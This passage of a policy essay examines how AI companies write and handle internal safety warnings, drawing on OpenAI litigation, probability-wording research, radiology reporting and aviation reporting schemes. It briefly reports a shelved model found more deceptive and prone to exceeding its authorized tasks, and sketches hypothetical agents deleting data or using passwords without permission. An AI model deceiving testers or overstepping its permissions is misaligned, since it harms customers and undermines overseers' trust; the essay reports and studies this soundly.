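Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now competes with it, sued the company in 2024 over becoming a for-profit business. Several former OpenAI leaders testified under oath in the case. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that chief executive Sam Altman had wrongly told her that lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. She also said Altman was at times deceptive, but she had wanted him to stay as chief executive after the board removed him in 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). OpenAI called the lawsuit an attempt to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

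The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) collects other internal warnings. Jan Leike, who led a team working on the control of advanced AI, told the board by email that the company was putting products and revenue first, "with alignment and safety coming third". In memos to the board, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", including about safety procedures. Neither man hedged, but Sutskever tried to limit who could read one of the memos. He said in a deposition that he had sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak.

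The complaint also describes a board meeting in December 2022 at which Altman said that a safety panel had approved many features of the forthcoming GPT-4. Board members asked for proof and learned from a written record that the panel hadn't approved some of them. By contrast, people close to the inquiry into Altman's conduct that followed the 2023 dispute said that nobody wrote a report. Altman believed that new board members had received oral briefings, but a person with direct knowledge called that a lie, and without a report outsiders can't tell who is right.

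Florida took much of this from a *New Yorker* article and from coverage of the Musk trial, so the complaint is weak independent confirmation. The Florida Attorney General's announcement of the lawsuit, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), accuses OpenAI of "suppressing internal safety warnings". Some examples in the complaint fit that charge better than others. Leike and Sutskever both got their warnings to the board, which suggests that a clear warning can reach the top of a company without resolving the concern.

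Another internal warning became public after a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's systems had flagged the suspect's ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the authorities, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. According to The Decoder, a spokesperson said the activity had not met the company's threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Altman later apologized to the town.

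Victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the police, but that the company's public relations side overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies this, saying that the head of global affairs took no part in the original decision and that public relations had no influence on it (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The investigators and the legal department both report to Kwon.

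Even if the lawyers are right about what the investigators wrote, a "credible" threat could fall short of a test that also requires it to be "imminent". Neither word gives a probability. Suppose 1,000 accounts each carried a 2% chance of an attack. Reporting them all would alert the police to about 20 people who would attack and 980 who would not. Some people would accept that many false alarms to prevent the attacks, and others would object to the loss of privacy. Executives can't make that choice deliberately if the memo describes the threat only as "credible".

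### Test results that stopped a release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

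In this case, bad news from inside the company reached the people who could act on it, and they called off a planned launch. It probably helped that the company had set standards the model could fail, because safety staff could then report a failed test without having to persuade executives that the danger was intolerable. But the public has seen only the decision and a short explanation, not the memos, so outsiders can't tell whether the memos were plainly worded, how much colleagues resisted or what the lawyers said.

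OpenAI also had reason to fear blame after the Hugging Face break-in, and the FTC's investigation was already under way. If that pressure strengthened the safety team's position, fear of blame improved the decision. In November OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Does the threat of exposure discourage candid writing?

The best evidence that the prospect of outside readers can change what employees write comes from Google. In 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. He described how Google had let employees' chats be deleted automatically and had trained staff to avoid certain words and to add lawyers to messages. Mehta was "taken aback by the lengths" to which the company went to avoid leaving a trail for regulators and opponents in court. However, those employees were discussing competition, not safety.

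A company loses more by silencing safety warnings than by allowing them, because staff may then fail to prevent an accident. Suppose a company faces a 5% chance of an accident that would cost it 100 in damages, and a fix that costs 2 would cut the chance to 1%. A written warning would raise the damages to 150, because victims could prove that the company knew. If the warning leads staff to make the fix, the company's expected loss is still only 3.5, including the fix, compared with 5 if nobody writes the warning and the fix isn't made.

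| What happens | Company's expected cost |
|---|---:|
| Nobody warns, and the company does nothing | 5% × 100 = 5 |
| Somebody writes a warning, and the company ignores it | 5% × 150 = 7.5 |
| Somebody writes a warning, and the company makes the fix | 2 + 1% × 150 = 3.5 |
| Somebody gives a spoken warning, which leads to the fix half the time | ½ × 3 + ½ × 5 = 4 |

With these invented figures, a company that acts on written warnings should want employees to write them, while a company that ignores them is better off if nobody does. This result depends on spoken warnings being less effective than written ones. If spoken warnings always led to the fix, they would cost the company only 3, and its lawyers would be right to prefer a phone call. The employee's position also differs from the company's, because an engineer can't make executives pay for the fix but may have to spend days answering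 lawyers' questions about the memo.

Defenders of the investigations can reply that consumer protection law punishes deception, not disclosure. Brinsa explains that to prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. An engineer's private doubt is not deception, but it becomes damaging if the company was advertising the opposite. The company can avoid that by making its public claims match what its staff believe. The states make a similar argument. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT was safe while the chatbot gave dangerous advice.

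That reply is right about deception but doesn't cover every legal claim. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which need not involve a false statement. It has to show a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. People injured in an accident may also sue over what a company knew and failed to do, even if it never misled them. A candid memo can therefore still hurt an honest company, particularly if a lawyer quotes the most alarming sentence and leaves out the page explaining why colleagues disagreed.

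Keeping quiet has legal risks too. Brinsa notes that the FTC's unfairness policy mentions sellers who withhold critical information or never produce it. The agency's advertising rules also require a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so a company that advertises an AI agent as "isolated" should have test records to support the word. Worthy's earlier finding that British officials usually feared lacking a record more than having one suggests that the pressure to keep records can be strong. The October demands are too recent to know whether they have changed how employees at AI companies write.

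### Why public memos are a poor sample

Memos mostly become public after an accident, a lawsuit or a quarrel among executives. Suppose employees across the industry write 1,000 serious warnings in a year, and managers deal properly with 900 and ignore 100. If 1% of the properly handled warnings become public, and 30% of the ignored ones do because harm or a dispute follows, the public sees 39 warnings, 30 of which were ignored. That is about 77% of the visible warnings, compared with 10% of all warnings.

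The wording is unrepresentative too. Lawyers and journalists quote the bluntest sentences they can find, so a reader of the Florida complaint might think that OpenAI's staff rarely hedge. The public record leaves out warnings that stayed in meetings, disappeared from chats or remained privileged, and the people who gave them may have been more worried about blame than Leike was. Companies also choose which successes to explain. OpenAI had more reason to explain why it shelved Astra than to mention a launch that went ahead over a safety team's objection.

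A random sample would be much better evidence. An outside team with access like an employee's, as METR now has at Anthropic, could sample 200 internal warnings from a single year and record how many gave a probability, how many recommended an action, and what the final decision-maker received. It could publish the totals without the memos. The company's lawyers would probably withhold privileged memos, so the team would need to report how many it couldn't read.

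## Warning formats that a reader can act on

In the hypothetical example, the engineer's 20% estimate reached an executive as "a few concerns", and no format required colleagues to pass the number on. Intelligence analysts, climate scientists and radiologists have designed formats meant to keep such information from getting lost, and researchers have tested some of them.

### What readers make of "very unlikely"

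In March 1951, American intelligence agencies judged that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had agreed on the wording, what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was jolted because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the other board members, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. A government that would move troops only if an attack was more likely than not should have moved them on some of those answers but not on others.

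Kent and a colleague drew up a table matching five phrases to rough odds, such as "probable" for about 75% and "almost certainly not" for about 7%. They reserved "possible", with no adjective, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. Writers can therefore legitimately use a phrase like "cannot be ruled out" to tell readers that the odds are unknown and that some contingency planning may be wise. Kent warned that readers would stop noticing "possible" if analysts attached it to trivial matters.

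Some colleagues thought the table gave language a bogus precision, and Kent never got it printed in every estimate. He also wrote that analysts facing a difficult judgment look for an expression that "absolves us completely of the responsibility" or distances them from the estimate. He admitted to writing such defensive hedges himself.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, adopted a similar table with seven terms. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at an American university to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probability the panel meant in each. One group saw no definitions, another could open the panel's table at any time, and two more saw a numerical range beside the term in each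 sentence.

| Term | The panel's definition | Median reading, words only | Median reading, range in the sentence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Printing the numerical range in the sentence cut the share of interpretations that fell outside the panel's definitions from 53% to 41%. The "words only" column includes people who could open the table, because access to it helped only slightly. The researchers had reworded some of the sentences about unlikely events, and a few contained double negatives, which may have added to the confusion.

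These differences are large enough to change decisions. A reader who takes precautions against any risk above 20% would take one if they interpreted "very unlikely" as 33%, but not if they interpreted it as 17%.

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, repeated the work with 25 samples in 24 countries. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that almost 11,000 people gave valid responses, and that readers in every sample took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. It recommends that the IPCC keep its terms, always print a numerical range beside them, and let authors narrow the range when the evidence allows. IPCC authors disagreed about whether to change anything. One told Verma, Howgego and Padma that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the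 existing terms and raised no serious objection. But the lack of objections doesn't show that policymakers understood the terms, because they would have no reason to object if they all misread a term in the same direction.

Anthropic has published no such table for "very low" and "low". These experiments suggest that adding one at the back of a risk report would help readers a little, and that giving the range in the same sentence as the term would help more.

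### Whether stating uncertainty costs trust

A developer may worry that giving a range will make the company look incompetent. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this worry in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, some participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other participants read similar texts about tigers or global temperature.

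Across the three topics, average trust in the number was 4.52 on a seven-point scale when the text mentioned no uncertainty, 4.31 when it gave a range, and 3.51 when it stated the uncertainty only in words. The difference between 4.52 and 4.31 was not statistically significant. Trust in the report's writers was 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, in the same order. In a second experiment, the verbal statement again lowered trust in the number, but its effect on trust in the writers did not replicate.

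Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same among 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They told participants that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% slightly lowered trust in the figure but not in the people who produced it. Saying only that the figure was uncertain could lower both. In a British study of 2,309 people, ranges also did little harm to trust when the figures were projections of future deaths.

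Kerr and colleagues cite a less encouraging experiment, in which giving a range for predicted COVID-19 deaths reduced general trust in scientists. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, review many such studies and find that the effect depends on the kind of uncertainty and the wording. They also describe evidence that when a vaccine turned out to work less well than officials had said, people lost less trust in a government representative if the first message had admitted uncertainty.

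Most of these participants were members of the public reading about statistics and health, and none was preparing a lawsuit, so the experiments don't show how a plaintiff's lawyer will use a company's numbers. They do suggest that a vague admission of doubt, the easiest defensive hedge to write, reduces public trust more than a range does.

### Why experts still resist numbers

In *Communicating Uncertainty* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2012), the decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff lists several reasons why experts don't express their uncertainty. Some worry, as intelligence agencies do, about implying too much precision, or think readers wouldn't understand a number. Others assume their doubts are obvious, were never taught how to express them, or expect to be punished for candor. Only the last reason is fear of blame, so training and a standard form could help many authors who wouldn't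 be helped by legal protection.

Fischhoff describes a survey from October 2005, when a strain of bird flu was causing alarm. Most of the public health experts gave it around a 10% chance of beginning to spread efficiently between people within three years. Technology experts preparing for the same meeting gave higher figures, probably because they noticed how worried the health experts were and inferred that a pandemic was likely. The health experts had good reason to worry about a 10% chance, since the group expected the disease to kill about 15% of those who caught it. But Fischhoff found no such probability in the extensive news coverage.

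No pandemic followed, so anyone who had inferred a 70% chance could accuse the experts of raising a false alarm. A published estimate of 10% would have given them a defense. Fischhoff argues more generally that stated probabilities can protect experts from unfair charges of overconfidence or underconfidence. Lawyers who see every number as a liability tend to overlook this protection, though it would be weaker for a company that had published 1% before a disaster.

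### How breast radiologists report suspicion

The American College of Radiology's Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) goes further than a list of defined words. Its standard categories connect what a radiologist sees to a range of probabilities of cancer, a next step and a later check.

If a screening mammogram looks normal or shows something plainly harmless, the patient returns to routine screening. If something needs a closer look, the radiologist assigns category 0, which means the assessment is incomplete, and calls the patient back for more images. The radiologist chooses a final category after reviewing them. The ranges below are from the manual's fifth edition, published in 2013.

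| Category | Assessment | Chance of cancer | Usual next step |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 1 or 2 | Negative or benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | New images in about six months |
| 4A | Low suspicion | Above 2%, up to 10% | Biopsy |
| 4B | Moderate suspicion | Above 10%, up to 50% | Biopsy |
| 4C | High suspicion | Above 50%, below 95% | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Biopsy |

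Category 6 covers cancers that a biopsy has already confirmed.

The 2% boundary works as an action threshold. If the harm of a biopsy, including worry and discomfort, is 1, then a 2% threshold implies that finding a cancer now instead of at the next visit prevents a harm of about 50. People can dispute that ratio, but the referring doctor no longer has to guess whether "malignancy cannot be excluded" is a reason to operate. Category 4 runs from 2% to 95%, a range that would be useless in most warnings but is acceptable here because the next step, a biopsy, is the same throughout. The subcategories matter after the biopsy, since a benign result should reassure a doctor less if the images belonged in 4C.

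The last step is to audit the categories against outcomes. Federal rules require American mammography clinics to follow up suspicious results and compare them with biopsy findings. Researchers can do the same on a larger scale. Berg and colleagues (2020) followed more than 40,000 women whom radiologists had placed in category 3 after a screening recall and found cancer in about 1.9% of them within two years, just inside the category's 2% limit. Elezaby and colleagues (2018) found cancer in about 8% of biopsies for category 4A, 22% for 4B and 69% for 4C, all within the intended ranges. But radiologists had used the subcategories in only about a third of category 4 examinations.

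The format has not removed excess caution. Lehman and colleagues (2017) examined about 1.7 million screening mammograms and found that almost half of radiologists called back more patients than the American College of Radiology recommends. Category 0, which calls for more imaging, has no probability attached, so a nervous radiologist can use it often without making a claim that a biopsy could contradict. Only an audit of the radiologist's recall rate would reveal the overuse.

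AI developers can copy the links between evidence, probability and action, but not the millions of outcomes that allow radiologists to check their ranges.

### Formats for AI tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard with 28 criteria for reporting how well a model does on chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score. Among other things, a developer has to explain which threat a test is relevant to, give a sample question, describe how hard staff tried to bring out the model's full ability, and compare the score with human experts' or explain why that isn't possible.

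The criteria on interpretation are the most useful to someone making a decision. To meet them, a developer states its conclusion, the action it is taking, what results would have changed that conclusion, and whether it wrote those down beforehand. It also predicts how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months, says how long staff had to consider the results before release, and reports any notable disagreement among staff.

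In one of McCaslin and colleagues' sample answers, an imaginary developer tells the British and American governments' AI institutes before testing that it will raise its model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that novices using the model do at least 30 percentage points better at a task, and another is that more than half of an expert panel thinks the model needs stronger safeguards. The institutes will then know if three conditions hold and the developer keeps the old rating.

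STREAM covers how developers report a test, not the test's quality, so a developer could get full marks for describing a poor test very well. The first version also leaves out experiments with human novices and open-ended attempts to provoke dangerous behavior, which may be better evidence about real attacks. It doesn't require developers to report the probability of an attack.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the paper's summary. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question and saying what evidence would have overturned the conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain what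 combination of results would have led to a higher rating. All three companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues had helped design it.

In one of their examples, OpenAI's report gave o3 and an older model, o1, the same score of 59% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments. OpenAI had used a version with one right answer per question. SecureBio, which made the test, later tried both models on a harder version that required every right answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1 in this area. SecureBio recommended the harder version only after the report came out, so this isn't evidence that OpenAI chose the easier one to look safe.

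Evaluation cards are meant to make results from different sources comparable. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, built software that gathers published scores and shows who ran each test, with what settings, and whether anybody else got a similar result. They applied it to 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organization had reported a score. When several had, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

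In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a short summary with fixed spaces for safety tests and outside risk assessments, along with a procedure for challenging a developer's claims. When they filled one in for the model Qwen3-4B-Base, they had to write "N.A." in both spaces. A reader notices a space marked "N.A." more easily than a missing paragraph, though it doesn't prove that nobody tested the model's safety. An EvalCard doesn't require a developer to estimate the chance of harm or to say what it will do about a bad score.

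Capability thresholds specify an action, which the cards do not. To be useful to outsiders, a threshold has to state the ability, the test, the result that counts as crossing it, and the safeguard that follows. Even a good threshold doesn't include how likely the harm is.

Thresholds also give small differences in score too much weight. If a company adds safeguards at a score of 85%, a model that scores 84% gets none of them, although the two scores may differ only by chance. Radiologists put borderline findings in category 3 and look again on a set date. A developer could similarly define a band just below the threshold and commit to retesting any model in it within, say, three months, or sooner if somebody finds a way to improve the model's performance.

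### Scoring a warning

The Brier score is a common measure of how well an author's probabilities match what happened. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

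Suppose an author believes that the probability is *p* but reports *r*. The author expects the event with probability *p*, so the expected loss is:

*L* = *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²

To find the report that makes this as small as possible, take the derivative with respect to *r*:

d*L*/d*r* = −2*p*(1 − *r*) + 2(1 − *p*)*r* = 2(*r* − *p*)

The derivative is negative when *r* is below *p*, positive when *r* is above it, and zero when they are equal. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the author reports exactly what they believe. Multiplying out the first formula shows the cost of doing anything else:

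*L* = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the penalty for misreporting. The second comes from the uncertainty of the event, and the author can't reduce it by changing the report. An author who believes a risk is 40% expects a loss of 0.24 from reporting 40%, 0.25 from reporting 50%, and about 0.36 from reporting 5%. In the earlier model of blame, the same author did best by writing "harm cannot be ruled out". That option isn't available under the Brier score, because a phrase without a probability can't be scored.

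A good average also requires telling dangerous cases from safe ones, an ability Fischhoff calls resolution. Suppose 10 of 100 possible incidents happen. A forecaster who says 10% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09. Another says 50% for 16 of them, 8 of which happen, and about 2.4% for the other 84, 2 of which happen. The second forecaster is just as well calibrated but gets a better score, about 0.06, and is much more useful to someone with money for only 16 precautions.

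Scoring works badly for catastrophes because they are rare. Suppose the true chance of an AI disaster is 1% a year. One company says 1%, and another says 0.1%. There is about a 90% chance that ten years pass without a disaster, in which case the company that said 0.1% scores better. The honest company scores better on average only because of the rare decades with a disaster. Other scoring rules penalize a confident miss more heavily, but there would still be too few disasters to score.

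Companies can forecast smaller events whose outcomes will be known within months. A company could state the chance that outside testers will find a serious way around its safeguards by June, that its next model will exceed a given score in biology, or that monitoring will catch an agent using a password without permission. If it gives 40 such events a 10% chance each, about four should happen. If the events are independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would see 12 or more happen less than one time in 1,000, so 12 would give readers good reason to doubt the company's other low estimates.

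This evidence is indirect. A company might predict test scores well and still misjudge a catastrophe that depends on politics, accidents or behavior nobody has seen. Its warnings may also prevent the events they describe. If staff predict a 40% chance of a break-in and then fix the weakness, the fact that no break-in happens doesn't show that their estimate was wrong. Forecasters can reduce this problem by predicting what tests will find before anything is fixed, or by giving one probability with the fix and another without it.

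### One paragraph, rewritten

An imaginary developer sells an AI agent that works inside its customers' computer systems. The first draft of its system card contains this paragraph:

> The model may occasionally behave in ways that users do not expect. We found no evidence of serious harm during extensive testing, but we cannot rule out adverse outcomes in some deployments. We take these risks seriously and will continue to monitor them.

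None of this is false, and it answers almost none of the five questions that readers need to ask about a risk statement. A better version might read:

> Even with the safeguards described here, we think there is about a 4% chance that within six months the model will delete or alter data without permission and cost at least one of our 1,000 customers about $1 million. Our staff's estimates range from 1% to 12%. In 2,000 test tasks designed to get the model to exceed its permissions, it did so 14 times. No test lasted more than eight hours, though some customers will run the model for days. We are therefore releasing it with file deletion turned off. Customers can turn it on only if they keep daily backups. We expect fewer than one violation in 10,000 sessions. If we see more than three in 10,000 in any month, we will conclude that our tests missed something, turn off file deletion for everyone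 within a day and publish a new estimate.

The new paragraph names an event and gives its probability. It describes the evidence, including the main gap in the testing, and says what the company is doing. It also gives a result that could appear within a month and would show the company was wrong.

Different readers can now reach different decisions. An insurer covering all 1,000 customers against one such loss faces an expected cost of about $40,000, so it might pay for another round of tests. If every customer is equally exposed, each one's share is about $40, or $120 at the top of the staff's range, so this risk alone doesn't justify spending $500 on extra protection. A customer that stores unusually valuable data can redo the calculation and might decide otherwise.

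The rewritten version is much easier to quote in a lawsuit, though it still contains plenty of doubt. The top of its range is twelve times the bottom, and it discloses that the tests were too short.

### False precision, gaming and dangerous details

The most common objection to such a paragraph is that nobody knows the chance is 4%. Staff may have guessed, and people may repeat the figure without its caveats. When Kent's office had to produce tables on a subject it could barely estimate, it printed a red warning across them in case somebody separated them from the text.

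A probability range answers part of the objection. Budescu and colleagues found that readers shown narrower ranges gave narrower interpretations, so people notice how precise an author claims to be. Fischhoff adds that most audiences are more likely to misunderstand words than numbers. But a range can be made up too. If experts have no basis for preferring 1% to 50%, they should follow Kent's advice and say that they can't estimate the probability, and explain what evidence would let them. A reader can then prepare for the possibility or pay to collect that evidence, without mistaking the experts' ignorance for a low risk.

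Companies can also game a format. A developer with a threshold of 85% has reason to pick the version of a test on which its model scores 80%. Recording the test and threshold with an outsider in advance makes this harder, though a company must still be free to correct a bad test if it explains the change. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may prefer to weigh all the evidence together rather than follow a rigid rule. They ask only for an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk, and the company could revise this set later.

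Forecasters can also game their scores. A forecaster who averages 0.24 on ten hard questions can bring the average down to about 0.024 by adding 90 questions whose answers are practically certain. An outside body could prevent this by asking every company the same questions. Mammography audits guard against gaming by tracking both the recall rate and the cancer detection rate. A radiologist who improves the recall rate by calling back fewer patients will miss more cancers, which lowers the detection rate. An AI evaluator could likewise track both the incidents a company failed to predict and the incidents it warned about that did not happen.

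Some details these formats ask for, such as a sample question about a pathogen, may be too dangerous to publish. STREAM lets a developer leave out such material if an independent body, such as a government AI institute, sees it and publishes a statement about it. The developer can also publish a question with the pathogen's name removed.

Readers then have to trust the independent body's judgment because they can't check it themselves. The developer can usually still publish its estimate of the risk. Even a rating published without details can do some harm, because attackers can use it to identify which model is worth stealing, but a developer that has announced stronger safeguards for a model has already revealed most of that information.

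## Incentives and protections for people who warn

Authors who expect to be punished for giving a probability will look for a way to avoid it, even when the disclosure format calls for one. Employers, lawmakers and courts can change that expectation by protecting people who warn clearly, penalizing people who stay vague, or both.

### What protection does in the model of blame

In the earlier model, the author hedged on every risk between 1.1% and 65.5%, because a hedge drew little blame whether or not harm followed. Suppose an employer now promises not to punish honest false alarms, so that the blame for one falls from 20 to 2. The expected blame for a clear warning becomes 2(1 − *p*), while the hedge still costs 1 + 9*p*. The hedge is cheaper when

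1 + 9*p* < 2 − 2*p*, so 11*p* < 1, and *p* < 1/11, or about 9.1%.

The author still says nothing about risks below 1.1%, so the range in which the hedge is safest shrinks to 1.1–9.1%.

Suppose the employer also stops accepting vague warnings as an excuse, and the blame for a hedge followed by harm rises from 10 to 60. The hedge now costs 60*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 59*p*. It beats silence only above 1/41, about 2.4%, and beats a clear warning only below 1/61, about 1.6%. No risk meets both conditions, so the author never hedges. A clear warning beats silence when

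2(1 − *p*) < 100*p*, so 2 < 102*p*, and *p* > 1/51, or about 2.0%.

The earlier reader faced ten dangers, with probabilities from 0.5% to 80%, and could pay 10 to prevent a loss of 100 from each. These are the results for that reader:

| Incentives | Author hedges | Author warns clearly | Reader's expected total loss |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Original model | 1.1% to 65.5% | Above 65.5% | 90.5 |
| Heavier blame for hedges only | 2.4% to 24.1% | Above 24.1% | 82.5 |
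| Lighter blame for false alarms only | 1.1% to 9.1% | Above 9.1% | 75.5 |
| Both changes | Never | Above 2.0% | 90.5 |
| Author gives each probability | Not applicable | Not applicable | 75.5 |

With both changes, the reader is no better off than at the start. The author now warns clearly about nine of the ten dangers, including one with a 2% chance, which is an even wider range of risks than the hedge covered. A reader who can't tell the warnings apart buys nine precautions.

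Lighter blame for false alarms works perfectly here, but only because the resulting warning threshold of 9.1% happens to be close to this reader's action threshold of 10%. A reader whose precautions cost 40 should act on only the three dangers with probabilities of 50%, 60% and 80%. But that reader learns from the warnings only that six dangers average 42%, and so takes precautions against all six. Protection makes authors willing to warn, but readers with different thresholds still need to know the probability of each danger.

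The model also assumes that nobody blames an author whose clear warning comes true. This fits an engineer, who can point to the memo, better than a company, whose warning may prove that it knew about the danger. Suppose the company loses 60 if harm follows a clear warning, the same as if harm follows a hedge. Its expected loss is then 2 + 58*p* with a clear warning and 1 + 59*p* with a hedge, so the hedge has the lower expected loss at every risk short of certainty. Engineers mainly need protection from punishment for false alarms, while companies mainly fear that their correct warnings will be used against them, and few existing schemes address both problems.

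### Reports from pilots and hospitals

On December 1, 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run it since 1976.

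NASA removes names from aviation safety reports before sharing them, and the FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or license suspension for a pilot who reported within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has had no other violation in the previous five years. The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes, and it does not prevent an injured passenger from suing.

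Pilots, controllers and others have filed more than two million reports. A change in Danish law gives a better idea of how protection affects reporting than that total does. In 2001 Denmark made controllers' reports confidential and largely free of penalties, except in cases such as gross negligence. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to a 2003 account by Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg, who worked for the country's air traffic control company.

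Most of the new reports concerned minor events that controllers previously hadn't bothered, or dared, to mention. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, which is a better measure of how much serious information the old rules had suppressed. Denmark had no comparison group, and the company also promoted the new system heavily, so the law may not explain the whole increase. The increase is still some of the best evidence that fear of punishment keeps people from reporting danger.

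Hospitals have a different kind of protection under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a listed patient safety organization, which studies errors from many hospitals. Courts generally can't order the hospital to hand over that analysis, and the hospital may not retaliate against an employee who reports in good faith. The protection doesn't cover the patient's medical record or facts the hospital collected for other purposes.

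The boundary has caused years of litigation. Florida's voters gave patients a right to see records of medical errors in 2004, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that hospitals couldn't use the federal act to withhold incident reports that state law required. A hospital lawyer who can't predict whether the hospital will be able to withhold a document may still advise staff to write less.

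The federal health department's inspector general reported in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization and that nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable. But the program protects them from lawsuits, so their approval is weak evidence that it made patients safer.

The reporting schemes for pilots and nurses deal mostly with events that have already happened. AI incident reports closely resemble the reports made under these schemes, but an AI risk report also estimates what might happen, and pilots and nurses don't usually have to defend forecasts.

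### Why apology laws disappointed their supporters

After a medical error, a doctor may want to apologize but fear that a lawyer will repeat the apology in court. By 2019, 39 states had passed laws that keep such apologies out of malpractice trials. Some protect only sympathy ("I'm sorry this happened"), while others also protect an admission of fault. Supporters expected doctors to apologize more and patients to sue less.

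Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and Kip Viscusi tested the second expectation in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019). They used eight years of claims data from an insurer that covered 90% of the country's physicians in one specialty. The laws made lawsuits more likely and raised the average payment for physicians who didn't regularly perform surgery, but had no substantial effect on either for surgeons. Overall, the laws did not lower liability risk and probably increased it.

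One likely reason is that patients can learn from an apology about an error they hadn't noticed. They can't quote the apology in court, but they can hire an expert to find the error in the medical record. Surgical errors are often obvious without an apology, which would explain why surgeons saw little change. An AI company's lawyers could have the same concern about a law that only kept incident reports out of court, because plaintiffs could still use the reports to find other evidence.

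The study measured lawsuits rather than candor, so doctors may have apologized more even though it didn't protect them. Earlier work by Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu was more favorable to the laws, finding that they sped up settlements in cases of severe injury.

Apology laws don't guarantee patients an explanation or compensation, and fuller disclosure has done better in at least one hospital system. The University of Michigan Health System began investigating errors, telling patients what had happened and offering compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. Claims may have been falling elsewhere in Michigan too, so the program's effect could be smaller.

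### What the state and European AI laws require

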